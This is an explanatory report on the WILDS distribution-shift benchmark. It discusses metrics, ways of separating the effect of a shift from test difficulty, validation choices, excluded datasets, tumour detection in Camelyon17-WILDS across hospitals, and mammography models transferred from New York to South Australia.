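| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment the cells received | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
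| OGB-MolPCBA | Structure of a molecule | Results of 128 laboratory tests | Family of similar molecules | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Photograph of a wheat field | Positions of the wheat heads | Place, time and sensor | Accuracy, averaged over domains | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
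| FMoW | Satellite image | Building type or land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household assets | Country, and urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token (a name or symbol) | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

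Several of these metrics deliberately stress the hard cases. The F1 score for one species combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of photographs correctly identified as the species, $FP$ is the number wrongly identified as it, and $FN$ is the number of photographs of it that the model missed. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose 99 photographs show a turkey and one shows an ocelot. A model that always answers "turkey" is 99% accurate, but its F1 scores are 99.5% for turkeys and 0% for ocelots, which gives a macro F1 of about 50%.

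Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above the rest, serves a similar purpose for the molecules. Only 1.4% of their results are positive, so a model that always predicted a negative would be 98.6% accurate.

Koh and colleagues had good reasons for their choice of metrics, but those metrics also make some gaps larger. On iWildCam, ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. On Py150, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on class and method names but by only 4.9 points on all tokens, because brackets and keywords are much the same in every repository. WILDS scores only the names because programmers mainly use autocomplete for those.

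The absolute scores also depend on simplifications that keep the datasets easy to use. RxRx1 is the clearest case, because the best entrants in an earlier public competition on the same cell images came close to 100% on the new batches, compared with 29.9% for the WILDS baseline. They had larger images with six colour channels instead of three, heavier models, and labels for some control samples in the test batches. Some also exploited the fixed layout of the experiments, which Koh and colleagues ask users not to do because it would not help with new experiments in general. A low OOD score in the table therefore doesn't show that the task is nearly impossible.

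### Wildlife cameras, online comments and satellite images

iWildCam contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. Ecologists usually train a model on existing cameras and then use it on new ones, so the benchmark trains on 243 cameras and tests on 48 others. Illumination, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation vary widely from one camera to the next, and so do the animals. About a third of the photographs show no animal at all. Because a fixed camera photographs the same background again and again, a model can learn which species to expect in front of which trees. Koh and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the drop. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, later counted the classes at each camera and found how strong this clue could be. The dataset has 182 classes, but half of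 the cameras recorded fewer than five of them and no camera recorded more than 24.

CivilComments consists of about 450,000 comments on news and other online articles, which crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. Earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments because they mention certain groups. Koh and colleagues therefore divided the comments mentioning each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 overlapping groups. Without the division by label, accuracy could be equal for two identities even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other. The groups are based on whom a comment mentions, and nothing is known about who wrote it. The standard model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of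 those in its worst group.

Much of that gap arose because toxic comments were rare. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal proportions of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. This also made it easier to see the bias the dataset was meant to expose. Models trained this way correctly classified 93% of non-toxic comments mentioning Christians, but only 72% of those mentioning Black people.

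In FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and schools. Governments and aid organisations could use such models to track development or plan relief, but the landscape changes as people build on it. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The images cover five world regions, with far fewer from Africa and Oceania than from the others.

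### Was it the shift, or was the new place harder?

Researchers usually measure a drop in performance by testing one model on held-out data from the training domains and on data from new domains. These are different test sets, and one may simply be harder than the other.

In GlobalWheat, models detect wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, which plant breeders count to compare varieties. The training photographs come from 18 sessions in five European countries, and the test photographs come from North America and Australia. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Growers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. So even a model trained on local fields might do worse in some of the test regions than the European model does in Europe.

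Let $A(P \to Q)$ be the accuracy of a model that learns from distribution $P$ and faces a test from distribution $Q$. The usual comparison is a sum of two parts:

$$A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}}) = \underbrace{A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - A(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}}) - A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

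To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new photographs, Koh and colleagues compared two models on the same test data. For one model, they moved half of the photographs from each test session into the training set and removed the same number of European ones. The other model was trained only on European photographs. On the remaining half of the test photographs, the first model was 63.3% accurate and the second was 49.6% accurate. The second model was 77.1% accurate on held-out European photographs, so of its 27.5-point drop in the new regions, about 13.8 points reflect harder photographs and 13.7 reflect the shift.

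How much of the error came from the shift, and how much from the difficulty of the images themselves, varied widely from field to field. At a site in Saskatchewan, training on local images raised accuracy only from 77% to 78%, so there was hardly any shift to correct. At four sessions in Kansas, it raised accuracy from around 50% to around 72%. In one of two sessions in Arizona, accuracy rose from 18% to 49%. The shift had a large effect there, but the photographs were hard even with local training because their contrast was strong and leaves hid some of the heads.

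The ideal comparison model would be trained only on data from the test domains. Most domains in WILDS have too few labelled examples for that, so Koh and colleagues used whichever of several comparisons the available data made possible.

| Comparison | How it obtains the ID score | What it controls for | Main weakness | Datasets in the table of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and test on the test distribution | Difficulty of the test data | Needs as much labelled data from the new domains as from the old | None |
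| Mixed-to-test | Train on both distributions, test on the test distribution | Difficulty of the test data | The model has to fit both distributions, so the ID score may be too low | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Train and test on the training distribution | Nothing about difficulty, unless the domains are interchangeable | A harder test set looks like a larger shift | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
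| Average | Report average accuracy in place of the worst group's | Nothing about difficulty | Some groups may be harder for any model | CivilComments, Amazon |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data before dividing it | The overall mixture of domains, but not the test set itself | The two test sets still differ | OGB-MolPCBA |

The train-to-train comparison is reasonable for iWildCam and Py150 because their creators randomly split many cameras or repositories between training and test, so neither set should be harder on average. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam could still differ by chance from the 243 training cameras, and Koh and colleagues saw large variation between cameras. They thought the iWildCam gap was big enough that it would remain under a stricter comparison, but they did not run one.

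Uncontrolled comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of a shift. On wheat, the train-to-train gap is about twice as large as the mixed-to-test gap. On RxRx1, it is smaller, at 6.0 points instead of 9.9, because the ID test set happened to contain more images of a cell type on which the model did poorly, which lowered the ID score.

The average comparison needs the most care. In the Amazon data, accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each reviewer contributes only 75 test reviews. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, its measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be about 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap in the table. Moving to new reviewers lowered average accuracy by only about three points. Most of the gap comes from real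 differences between reviewers, which also exist among reviewers in the training data. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that give little indication of their star ratings.

The gaps in the results table do not all measure the same thing, so ranking the datasets by gap would be a mistake. CivilComments has the largest gap, but it compares performance on all comments with performance on the worst of 16 groups. The mixed-to-test rows are the best evidence that the shift itself lowers performance, because models do better on the same test examples when the training data include similar ones.

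### Choosing a model without seeing the test

Developers train many versions of a model, varying the settings and training time. They normally choose the version that does best on a validation set, which they keep separate from the training and test data. Researchers who study distribution shift disagree about which validation set to use.

Koh and colleagues chose models using an OOD validation set, taken from domains that appear in neither training nor test. For iWildCam, it contains photographs from another 32 cameras. They reasoned that a model that does well on one set of unfamiliar cameras would probably do well on another. But a year earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that choosing by ID validation gave better OOD results on DomainBed, a collection of older image benchmarks. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. DomainBed datasets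 tend to have a few very different domains, such as cartoons and photographs, so performance on one may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

The WILDS comparison of validation methods covers six datasets. Choosing models by out-of-distribution (OOD) rather than in-distribution validation raised the test score from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam, from 65.8 to 70.3 on Camelyon17 and from 31.9 to 32.8 on FMoW. It made no difference on the other three. All three gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the results show at most that OOD validation does no harm on these datasets.

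Irie and colleagues doubted that performance on the out-of-distribution validation set is a reliable guide to test performance. They saved iWildCam models every 1,000 training steps, then picked one by validation accuracy and another by validation F1. The model picked by accuracy was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). On FMoW, one of their models had higher worst-region accuracy than the official baseline on the validation set (50.2% against 48.9%) but lower on the test set (31.4% against 32.3%). They argue that this is unsurprising, because the validation and test domains are also out of distribution relative to each other.

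These are single comparisons with three training runs each, and the FMoW difference on the test set is within the noise. In Irie and colleagues' other FMoW results, where the improvement was larger, the model that did better in validation also did better on the test set. When they reduced the batch size, the number of images the model processes before each update, from 64 to 20, worst-region accuracy rose from 50.2% to 52.4% in validation and from 31.4% to 34.4% on the test set.

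When plain ERM was also given a higher learning rate and saved more often, it reached 34.8%, about the same as the 34.6% of Fish, a method designed for distribution shift. A new method can therefore seem to help merely because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

A practical objection to OOD validation is also that it requires labelled data from at least one extra domain, which a developer could add to the training set instead. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their ERM models make some indirect use of domain information through OOD validation, although they call the effect very mild.

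### When two shifts combine

FMoW's low score comes almost entirely from one region in one period. The model that learned from images before 2013 gave these results on new locations:

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
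| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |

Testing either shift alone would not have given a developer much warning. On images from the training years, Africa was among the regions with the highest accuracy. Comparing years without separating the regions would have shown average accuracy falling from 59.7% to 53.0%, a noticeable but hardly alarming drop.

Later images may be harder for any model, so Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison, replacing half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and the gap between average and worst-region accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 9. Most of the regional disparity therefore depends on the change over time, though some remains without it.

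The cause is less clear. A shortage of training images does not seem to be enough to explain the failure, because Oceania also has few and the model did much better there. Africa has a different mix of buildings from the other regions, with many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. But the model did well in Africa before 2013, so that difference can't explain the failure by itself unless the mix within Africa also changed. Koh and colleagues checked whether a new satellite sensor was the cause, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping when the sensor came into use in 2014. Their best guess is that Africa's infrastructure is less like that of the data-rich regions and changed more over the period.

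PovertyMap shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its models estimate household assets in African villages from satellite images, and the test countries are absent from training. Across all villages, the correlation between estimated and actual wealth fell from 0.82 to 0.78 in new countries. Some of that correlation comes from just telling urban areas from rural ones. Within the type of area where the model did worse, usually rural, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.45, a drop three times as large.

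However, shifts do not always compound. In the Amazon data, the gap in accuracy between the average reviewer and the one at the 10th percentile was 17.4 points for reviewers seen in training and 18.1 for new ones.

### The datasets that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues left out datasets with no appreciable drop in performance. They also left out some where, according to Stanford AI Lab's blog post on the benchmark, the performance disparities resulted from factors other than distribution shift. The rejected datasets came from driving, policing, computational biology and customer reviews.

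On the BDD100K driving data, the model had to identify which types of object appear in a street scene, and its performance held up under changes in weather, time and location. Other researchers had found that performance dropped on the same data when models had to locate objects or trace their outlines. Koh and colleagues speculate that shifts reduce performance more on harder tasks. If so, the severity of a shift depends on the task, and a change from sunshine to rain that is harmless for one use of a camera can be serious for another.

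WILDS reports only modest performance drops for many of the shifts tested in customer reviews, including new users and later years on Yelp, and new product categories and later years on Amazon. The benchmark leaves out these Amazon shifts but includes the one across reviewers.

The policing data record stops by New York police under the stop-and-frisk policy. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Noisier records for the affected groups, possibly caused by biased policing, are a likelier explanation than subpopulation shift. The disparities did not shrink when Koh and colleagues trained models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results, and the affected groups were not rare in the data, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of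 the stops. Black people stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely than White people to have a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any software meant to improve it, and used the data only as an example of what arises in practice.

In the biology data, the task was to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA in new types of cell. Performance fell, but no model did well on all the cell types at once, even with training data from all of them. Some cell types were also harder than others. A low score could therefore be due to an inadequate model or inadequate inputs rather than the change of cell type, and the dataset would have failed the test of leverage.

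All ten WILDS datasets show a drop in performance because the benchmark included only datasets that had one. It is good evidence that shifts can do serious harm in many fields, but it doesn't show how often they do. Counting the rejected datasets wouldn't give a rate either, because Koh and colleagues did not choose their candidates at random. A developer deploying a model in a new hospital or country can't assume a loss of ten or twenty points from these figures, and has to measure it.

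### WILDS in 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark, though often only parts of it. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) tests a new training method on FMoW and iWildCam. It treats years and camera locations as domains and filters them first, which leaves 64 camera locations for iWildCam, compared with 243 in the official training set. Its scores may therefore not be directly comparable with older ones.

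Other papers use the WILDS data for purposes besides testing training methods. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and aims for the set to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a warning sign that the technique is no longer keeping to that rate. The rate held up on CivilComments and Amazon, so they served as examples where no warning should appear. Evidently, a dataset can cause a large drop on one measure without affecting another much.

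*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites WILDS to support the view that a test result holds only for the users, environments and conditions in which it was measured. For example, evidence that a self-driving car works on certain roads in certain weather is not enough to show that it works on other roads or in other weather.

The labelled data have not changed since 2021. According to the WILDS website, a later update added unlabelled data to eight datasets but kept the labelled data and metrics the same, so that old and new results remain comparable. The software is dated. The original experiments used Python 3.8.5, according to WILDS's *Get started* page, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists the last code change as January 2024.

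The baseline scores are even more dated as a measure of what models can do. On iWildCam, the 31.0 in the table of results comes from a ResNet-50, a modest network even in 2021. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* lists published results from December 2022 with a macro F1 of 41.4 for ordinary training of a much larger pretrained network and 46 for a more refined way of fine-tuning one. The second figure nearly equals the original ID score of 47.0, but that doesn't mean the gap has closed, because a stronger model probably does better on familiar cameras too. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report both scores, since the OOD score measures how well a model works in a new place and the difference measures how much performance it loses there.

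The benchmark's age creates two further problems. First, researchers have been able to test their methods on the same test sets for more than five years, so each published improvement may partly reflect the peculiarities of those sets. This risk is greatest for datasets with few test domains, such as Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital. Second, large models are now trained on public text, code and images that may include the test examples. Koh and colleagues guarded against this in Py150 by assigning to the training set every repository that their code model might have been pretrained on. If a current model was trained on most of the public code on GitHub, its training data probably includes many of the test repositories, so they are no longer new domains for that model.

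## Tumour detection across five hospitals

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes under the arm. To check for this, surgeons remove some of the nodes and pathologists look for tumour cells in thin slices of them. The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset tests whether a model trained to detect tumours in slices from three hospitals can also detect them in slices from another.

### From slide to patch

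The slides come from Camelyon17, a research competition that collected 1,000 of them from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists had outlined the tumours on only 50, ten from each hospital, and Koh and colleagues built their dataset from those.

A digitised slide can take up several gigabytes, too much for an ordinary network to process at once. Koh and colleagues therefore shrank each slide to a quarter of its width and height and cut it into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each a little under a tenth of a millimetre across. They moved the cutting window 32 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area.

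The label depends only on the central square of 32 by 32 pixels. If that square contains even one pixel of outlined tumour, the label is "tumour". If it contains no tumour and at least 20% of it is tissue, the label is "normal", even if the patch contains tumour nearer its edge. Koh and colleagues discarded the remaining patches, whose centres were mostly empty background.

Most tissue on these slides is healthy. The dataset balances the classes by including nearly all the tumour patches and a random sample of normal ones, so half of the patches from each hospital show tumour. A model that always gives the same answer is therefore 50% accurate. The patient counts below come from Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), who used the same data in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*.

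| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patients | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 26 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 3 | The same 30 | The same 26 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 1 | 10 | 8 | 34,904 |
| Test | 1 | 10 | 9 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from those of the other hospitals. The drop in accuracy there is therefore probably larger than it would be at a typical new hospital.

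### Accuracy at each hospital

Koh and colleagues trained the standard model, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121, from scratch with ERM. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, and from each run they kept the version that did best at the validation hospital.

| Where the patches came from | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
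| Validation hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Test hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The model was about 93% accurate at the training hospitals and about 70% accurate at the test hospital. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the ID validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches and often overlap them. A developer who had tested the model only at the validation hospital, which was also not used in training, would have expected about 85% accuracy elsewhere.

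The large variation between runs at the test hospital is an example of underspecification. Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well at both the training and the test hospitals, but that nothing in the training or validation data reliably distinguished those runs from the others. Accuracy varied less at the validation hospital, partly because the researchers had used its data to choose which version of the model to keep from each run.

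Such variation makes it hard to compare training methods. If researchers run two equally good methods three times each, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about five points, so one method could easily look much better by luck. With ten runs each, the standard error is about three points. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset and three on most of the others.

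The length of training can matter more than the seed. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained network on the three training hospitals and compared versions from different points in the same run. The version that ordinary validation selected was 53.1% accurate at the test hospital, barely better than guessing. The paper's method used unlabelled images from the test hospital to find another version, which was 73.2% accurate. The first version was badly overconfident. Its average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 1.94, while a model that always gave a probability of 50% would have scored 0.69. On many datasets, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, but Camelyon17-WILDS is a known exception.

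### Adding one slide from the test hospital

To check whether the test hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide from that hospital into the training set and tested on the other nine. The slide contained about 6% of the hospital's patches and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set.

Accuracy on the nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Such a small addition would probably not have helped this much if the patches had been hard for any model. The gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, although accuracy still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

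Accuracy drops by about 22 points from the training hospitals to these nine slides, and in the experiment roughly 12 of those points were attributable to the shift. The other ten could reflect harder patches, or a part of the shift that one slide was not enough to correct. Koh and colleagues thought that more local slides would probably have raised accuracy further, but they moved only one to keep enough test data. A small weakness is that the hospital's ten slides come from nine patients, so there is a one in five chance that the slide they moved came from the same patient as a test slide.

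### Stain, scanner and stage

Pathologists colour these slides with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The resulting colours vary between laboratories. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows sample patches from two of the hospitals, and one hospital's patches have a pink cast while the other's are more purple.

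In the study's hypothetical example, one hospital mainly does preventive examinations and the other mainly treats cancer. Colour would then predict disease because it identifies the hospital, similar to what Zech and colleagues found with X-rays. Colour cannot predict tumours this way in Camelyon17-WILDS, because half of the patches from every hospital show tumour.

Colour can also predict the label within a hospital. Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches separately for the three training hospitals, and the average colours differed enough for a model to use a simple cut-off. This is probably because tumours are often crowded with large nuclei, which take up the purple dye.

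A cut-off that works at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose each patch has a score for how purple it is. At the training hospitals, normal patches average 40 and tumour patches 60, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 50 classifies 84% of patches correctly. At a new hospital, weaker purple dye lowers every score by 15 points.

| | Training hospitals, cut-off 50 | New hospital, cut-off 50 | New hospital, cut-off 35 |
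|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches detected | 84% | 31% | 84% |
| Normal patches cleared | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 65% | 84% |

Tumours are as easy to tell apart from normal tissue at the new hospital as before, but the model uses the wrong cut-off. A few labelled patches from there would be enough to correct it, which may partly explain why one slide helped so much.

Further evidence points to staining. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research that found staining was the main difference between these hospitals. Networks trained on images with randomly varied stain colours also do much better at the test hospital.

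The scanner may also contribute. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the five hospitals' scanner makes. The validation hospital used the same make as two of the training hospitals, but the test hospital used one that no other hospital had. This fits the higher accuracy at the validation hospital. But the test hospital differs in both stain and scanner, so comparing it with the validation hospital cannot separate the two effects.

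The patients differ too, with more later-stage cancer at one training hospital than at the other two. Stage depends on the number and size of the tumours in the lymph nodes, and Gao and colleagues found that it is linked to how the cells look. A model could therefore do worse at a hospital whose patients have kinds of tumour that were rare in training. Slides with larger tumours also contribute more patches, so the patients with the most extensive disease have the most influence on accuracy.

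### Inputs or labelling rule?

Stain, scanner and stage all change the distribution of images, $P(x)$. Concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, might also occur if tissue that looks the same received different labels at different hospitals. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each kind of shift.

Let $A_{jk}$ be the accuracy of a model on images distributed as at hospital $j$ and labelled by the rule of hospital $k$, where 0 is the hospital that supplied the training data and 1 is the new one. The total drop is $A_{00} - A_{11}$. The effect of changing the images may depend on whether the labelling rule has already changed, so Zhang and colleagues average over both orders:

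$$\text{inputs} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{00} - A_{10}) + (A_{01} - A_{11})\right]$$

$$\text{labelling rule} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{00} - A_{01}) + (A_{10} - A_{11})\right]$$

These are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The two parts always add up to the total drop. For example, suppose accuracy is 90% at the old hospital and 70% at the new one. Suppose also that it would be 72% if only the images changed and 86% if only the labelling rule changed. The change in images accounts for $(18 + 16)/2 = 17$ points of the drop, and the change in the labelling rule accounts for $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$.

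The two mixed cases cannot be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by importance weighting. They trained classifiers to tell the two hospitals' data apart and used these classifiers to compute the weights.

They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to turn each patch into a fixed list of features, then trained a linear classifier on these features for each of the five hospitals. They tested each classifier at the other four hospitals, making 20 comparisons. The method attributed most of the drop in performance to changes in the inputs and little to changes in the labelling rule.

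The result is plausible but not conclusive. Importance weighting needs overlap between the two hospitals' patches, and differences in colour may leave little. Zhang and colleagues found that their weights were somewhat unstable. The division also depends on their assumption that the image determines the label, which they made because pathologists label what they see. If they had instead treated the tumour as the cause of the image, they would have divided the drop between $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$. Balancing the classes makes $P(y)$ the same at every hospital, so the whole drop would have been attributed to $P(x \mid y)$. Even if a change in the inputs caused the drop, the method doesn't show whether that change came from the stain, the scanner or the patients.

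### Replications in 2026

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained the same kind of network from scratch with nearly the same settings. They chose the final version by its accuracy at the training hospitals, because they assumed a developer would have no labels from elsewhere. That version was 96.6% accurate on ID validation patches, 78.7% at the WILDS validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. The test-hospital figure is well within the variation between Koh and colleagues' runs.

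Vadlamani and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of the patches at the two outside hospitals show tumour. The true share is 50%, but the model's average predicted probability of tumour was 33.9%. The model missed tumours more often than it raised false alarms, as happens in the cut-off example when a new hospital's purple dye is weaker.

Siddique and colleagues made a stricter comparison by keeping some patients from the training hospitals out of training, so their internal test used new patients as well as new patches. They trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network), their own network called Evidence Field, and a small vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into squares and learns how they relate. Each result below comes from averaging the predictions of three training runs.

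| Network | Measure | New patients at training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | 91.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| | Tumour patches detected | 65.9% | 25.3% | 44.5% |
| | Normal patches cleared | 98.9% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| | AUC | 97.8% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Vision transformer | Accuracy | 89.2% | 76.1% | 67.3% |
| | Tumour patches detected | 61.2% | 62.1% | 47.9% |
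| | Normal patches cleared | 98.0% | 90.2% | 86.6% |
| | AUC | 94.5% | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| Evidence Field | Accuracy | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| | Tumour patches detected | 84.5% | 76.7% | 85.7% |
| | Normal patches cleared | 96.1% | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| | AUC | 97.3% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

The ResNet-18's accuracy of 91.0% on new patients isn't directly comparable with the 93.2% in the original experiment, because only 24% of the patches in this internal test show tumour. The network missed a third of those. With balanced classes, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 82.4%, and the vision transformer's would give 79.6%. So a sizeable part of the drop in the original results may come from testing on new patients, and would then have appeared even at the training hospitals. This is only a rough indication, because the internal test had just three patients.

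At both outside hospitals, the ResNet-18 missed many more tumours than before, while the share of normal patches it labelled normal fell by less than ten points. A misplaced cut-off, as in the earlier example, would produce lopsided errors of this kind. But a uniform change in colour would leave the order of the scores the same and so would not affect the AUC, which fell by more than 20 points at both hospitals. The network was worse at telling tumour from normal tissue at these hospitals, so moving the cut-off would have corrected only some of its mistakes.

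The ResNet-18 did worse at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, the reverse of the original result, so which hospital is harder evidently depends on the model. An unfamiliar make of scanner cannot explain the ResNet-18's failure at the validation hospital.

Evidence Field did much better than the other two, with 10,550 trainable parameters compared with the ResNet-18's 11 million. It measures colour partly relative to the average of the same patch, which should help if staining is a large part of the problem, but no experiment isolated this feature's effect. Siddique and colleagues also tried four versions of their own network and only one of each competitor, and they had worked with data from the two outside hospitals before.

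All three networks in this comparison started from random weights. Large pretrained networks can do much better at the test hospital.

### Few patients and one country

The 85,054 test patches come from only nine patients. Patches from one patient resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of patches from different people. When Siddique and colleagues resampled whole patients to account for this, the 95% interval for the ResNet-18's AUC ran from 50% to 85% at the test hospital and from 39% to 87% at the validation hospital. With intervals this wide, the network could rank patches from such hospitals fairly well or no better than chance.

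All five hospitals are in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues note that hospitals elsewhere may see patients of different ages and backgrounds, and different subtypes of cancer. The dataset can test little of this variation.

Balanced classes also make it hard to judge from the scores how well a model would work in practice, because tumour is much rarer on real slides. If 1% of patches showed tumour, a model with the ResNet-18's error rates at the test hospital would be right about only one in 22 of the patches it flagged as tumour.

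Doctors need a diagnosis for the whole patient, and patch accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model can provide one. A model that misses half of the patches in a large tumour may still find the tumour, while a few false alarms on a healthy slide can make the cancer appear to have spread. The original competition asked for the stage of each patient's cancer, based on all of that patient's slides, but its training and test sets both included slides from all five hospitals, so it did not test models on new hospitals. According to Siddique and colleagues, the pathologists did not mark every isolated tumour cell, so some patches labelled "normal" may contain cancer.

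## Mammography models moved to new clinics

Many countries invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms, which are breast X-rays that radiologists check for early signs of cancer. Mammography models can be tested on many more patients than the 43 whose tissue slides make up Camelyon17-WILDS, because screening programmes hold the records of hundreds of thousands of women.

Mammograms differ between clinics because manufacturers use several types of X-ray detector and each applies its own processing to the raw image before a radiologist sees it, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025). Britain's screening programme does not routinely keep the raw images because storage costs too much, so a model there normally has to work with processed ones.

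### Two New York models in South Australia

In 2021, researchers in South Australia published a test of two models from New York University (NYU) on mammograms from the state's public screening service. Both models take four images, two views of each breast, and estimate the chance of cancer. One also takes heatmaps, which show how likely each small patch of an image is to contain a malignant or a benign lesion. A separate network, trained on 4,013 outlines that NYU radiologists drew by hand, makes the heatmaps.

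The researchers first ran both models unchanged on mammograms from 1,003 local women: 469 with cancer, 44 with benign lesions, and 490 of similar ages with neither. They then trained the models on mammograms from about 4,500 other women from the same service, once starting from the NYU weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and once from random weights.

| AUC, with 95% confidence interval | Images only | Images and heatmaps |
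|---|---|---|
| NYU model on NYU's test set | 83.0% (82.4–83.6) | 88.6% (88.3–88.9) |
| NYU model, unchanged, in South Australia | 75.8% (72.6–78.8) | 84.5% (81.9–86.8) |
| Retrained locally from the NYU weights | 82.4% (79.7–84.9) | 86.3% (84.0–88.5) |
| Trained locally from random weights | 65.8% (62.2–69.1) | 85.9% (83.5–88.2) |

The image-only model clearly did worse in South Australia than at NYU and better after retraining. The unchanged model's interval in South Australia overlaps neither the NYU interval nor the retrained model's interval, and those two overlap each other.

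The model with heatmaps also scored lower in Australia than at NYU, and again the two intervals do not overlap. But its three Australian intervals all overlap one another, so the results do not establish that retraining improved it. The retrained version's interval just reaches the NYU interval and the interval for the version trained from random weights just misses it, but this difference is too small to be meaningful.

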